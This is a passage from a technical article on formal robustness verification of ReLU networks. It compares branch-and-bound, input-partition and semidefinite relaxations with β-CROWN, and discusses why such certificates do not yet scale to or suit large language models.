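Fast, loose bounds are useful because a graphics processor can compute thousands of them at once, and β-CROWN has had considerable success with this approach. But the number of cases to check can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs that must be split. If a loose relaxation requires splitting 30 ReLUs, the verifier may have to check 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion. A tighter relaxation that requires only 10 splits leaves 1,024 cases, and would take less total time even if each bound took a million times as long to compute.

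Mao and colleagues proved that, under branch and bound, their strongest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more cases than a single-neuron relaxation, and that in one example it needs exponentially fewer. The proof assumes that the search continues until every bound is exact, and that the single-neuron method closes a case only when no undecided ReLUs remain. A certifier can stop as soon as a bound crosses zero, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

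Where a verifier splits also matters. *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) splits the set of permitted inputs instead of the ReLUs. In the example above, cutting the square along the diagonal x₁ = x₂ gives two triangles, and the network is linear on each, so the linear relaxation becomes exact. Cutting the square at x₁ = ½ lowers the bound only from 1.5 to 1.33.

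Anderson and colleagues proved that splitting the inputs tightens both linear and semidefinite relaxations, and that a suitable partition removes the linear relaxation's error, though it can have a great many parts. Finding the best split into just two parts is NP-hard, so they minimise a worst-case estimate of the error, which has a closed-form solution. For the semidefinite program, they measure how far the solution matrix is from rank one and show that evenly spaced cuts along a given direction are best by this measure. They tested the method on small classifiers for the Iris dataset, which has four input features.

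The branch-and-bound method of Lan and colleagues splits neither single ReLUs nor single inputs. The quadratic form in each ReLU equation has at most one negative eigenvalue, and its eigenvector defines a weighted sum t of neuron values. Let s be the matrix's stand-in for t². If s equalled t² for every ReLU, the relaxation would be exact. The semidefinite constraint already ensures that s ≥ t², and if t lies between l and u, a chord limits s from above:

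s ≤ (l + u)t − lu.

The largest possible difference between s and t² is then (u − l)²/4. Halving the interval divides this by four, so for an interval from −1 to 2 it falls from 2.25 to about 0.56. The algorithm always splits the interval with the largest violation, and in principle it converges to the true optimum.

Each cell in the table gives the percentage of 100 images that a method certified and the average time per image.

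| Network | Layered program | With eigenvector cuts and branching | β-CROWN | Attack bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv, MNIST | 91, 2,036 s | 92, 2,161 s | 88, 8 s | 94 |
| MLP-SDP, MNIST | 84, 6,643 s | 84, 6,800 s | 76, 65 s | 84 |
| 6×100, MNIST | 75, 1,034 s | 80, 1,379 s | 78, 238 s | 91 |
| 9×100, MNIST | 35, 446 s | 47, 625 s | 69, 461 s | 86 |
| 6×200, MNIST | 92, 3,180 s | 93, 3,875 s | 84, 190 s | 96 |
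| 3×20, CIFAR-10 | 17, 3,663 s | 18, 5,315 s | 17, 0.3 s | 20 |

The semidefinite method certified 9 more images than β-CROWN on the 6×200 network and 22 fewer on the deeper 9×100. β-CROWN was usually much faster, but it used a graphics processor. Adding cuts and branching raised the semidefinite method's average time by less than half, so it cannot have explored many branches on most images. The test therefore doesn't show how many images a longer search would certify.

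The iterative method of Lan and colleagues tightens the layered program without branching. Its extra equations come from neurons that are always on. Affine-image SDP-CROWN instead combines branching with fast bounds.

### Distance from current models

The table compares the largest networks mentioned so far with a large language model.

| Method | Network | Size |
|---|---|---|
| SDP-FO | CNN-B, CIFAR-10 | 2 million parameters, 20,000 activations |
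| SDP-CROWN | ConvLarge, CIFAR-10 | 2.47 million parameters, 65,000 neurons |
| Bound propagation with branching (α,β-CROWN) | VGG16 | 138 million parameters |
| None | DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model | 671 billion parameters |

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024 that is no longer among the newest, has about 4,900 times as many parameters as VGG16 and about 270,000 times as many as the largest network in the SDP-CROWN tests. Interior-point methods are limited to even smaller networks. Lan and colleagues reached about 10,000 neurons, on a network that interval arithmetic could mostly certify by itself. Semidefinite methods have computed Lipschitz bounds for ImageNet classifiers, but a valid bound can be far too large to certify a useful radius.

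DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and represents each token, a word or piece of a word, by 7,168 numbers in each layer. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore produces at least 437 million activations. The 200 vectors that SDP-FO stores for its eigenvalue estimates would take about 700 gigabytes, which a cluster could hold. The full matrix for the final eigenvalue check would take about 1.5 billion gigabytes. The smallest eigenvalue would also have to be above about −5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to keep the repair term below 0.1.

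A faster eigenvalue check would not be enough, because relaxations also loosen with depth, as the layered program's results on 6×100 and 9×100 show.

Language models are also transformers, whose attention layers do more than apply ReLUs to weighted sums. An attention layer multiplies activations by each other to score how relevant each token is to every other token. It then turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. A semidefinite relaxation can represent the products directly as entries of its lifted matrix. The division can also be rewritten as a product, but the exponential is not quadratic and needs separate bounds.

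Certified transformers have been far smaller than current language models. In 2021, Bonaert and others used a tool called DeepT to certify transformer-based text classifiers against an attacker who may replace any word with a synonym. DeepT propagates sets of possible values through the network and does not use semidefinite programming.

### What the certificate covers

Even an exact verifier proves only the property it is given. For images, this property is nearly always that no change within a small norm ball alters the label, which leaves out many changes that people consider minor. If a handwritten digit moves one pixel to the left, pixels along the edge of each stroke can change from 0 to 1. That is ten times the perturbation of 0.1 used in the MNIST tests, so the certificate does not cover it. Certificates of this kind also do not cover a sticker on a road sign or show that the network's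 original answer was right.

Raghunathan and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that many successful attacks make plainly visible but inconspicuous changes, or reword a sentence without changing its meaning. Such changes had no well-defined mathematical model. These examples show that norm-ball guarantees are not sufficient against real adversaries, although the paper calls them "sufficient but not necessary". The paper's relaxation can handle any set of inputs that linear and quadratic constraints describe, such as uniform changes in brightness, but it is hard to write such constraints for everything that looks like the same road sign.

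A norm ball makes even less sense for a language model. The model turns each token into a vector, and a small ball around that vector may contain no other token's vector. A certificate for the ball would then cover no other prompt.

A useful specification would start with a set of prompts, such as every version of a question in which certain words may be swapped for listed synonyms. Twenty words with five options each give about 95 trillion prompts. A verifier can enclose the vectors for each word's options in a convex set and bound the network's output for all the prompts at once, but the convex set also contains vectors that correspond to no word, which loosens the bound.

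The specification must also define which outputs are acceptable. A verifier could try to prove that the first token of the answer is the same for every prompt in the set. This is the same problem as for image classifiers, with tokens as classes. But the proof would guarantee little, since an answer that begins with a refusal can still give the forbidden information later. A property of the whole answer has to cover many steps, because the model generates one token at a time and takes its own earlier output as input. The result on narrow networks that run repeatedly suggests that verifying such a property is hard even for tiny models.

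For most properties people care about, nobody has a formula to put into the verifier. "The answer contains no instructions for making a weapon" is as hard to define mathematically as "the picture shows a dog". A developer could train a second network to recognise harmful answers and verify the two together, but the proof would then depend on the second network classifying answers correctly.
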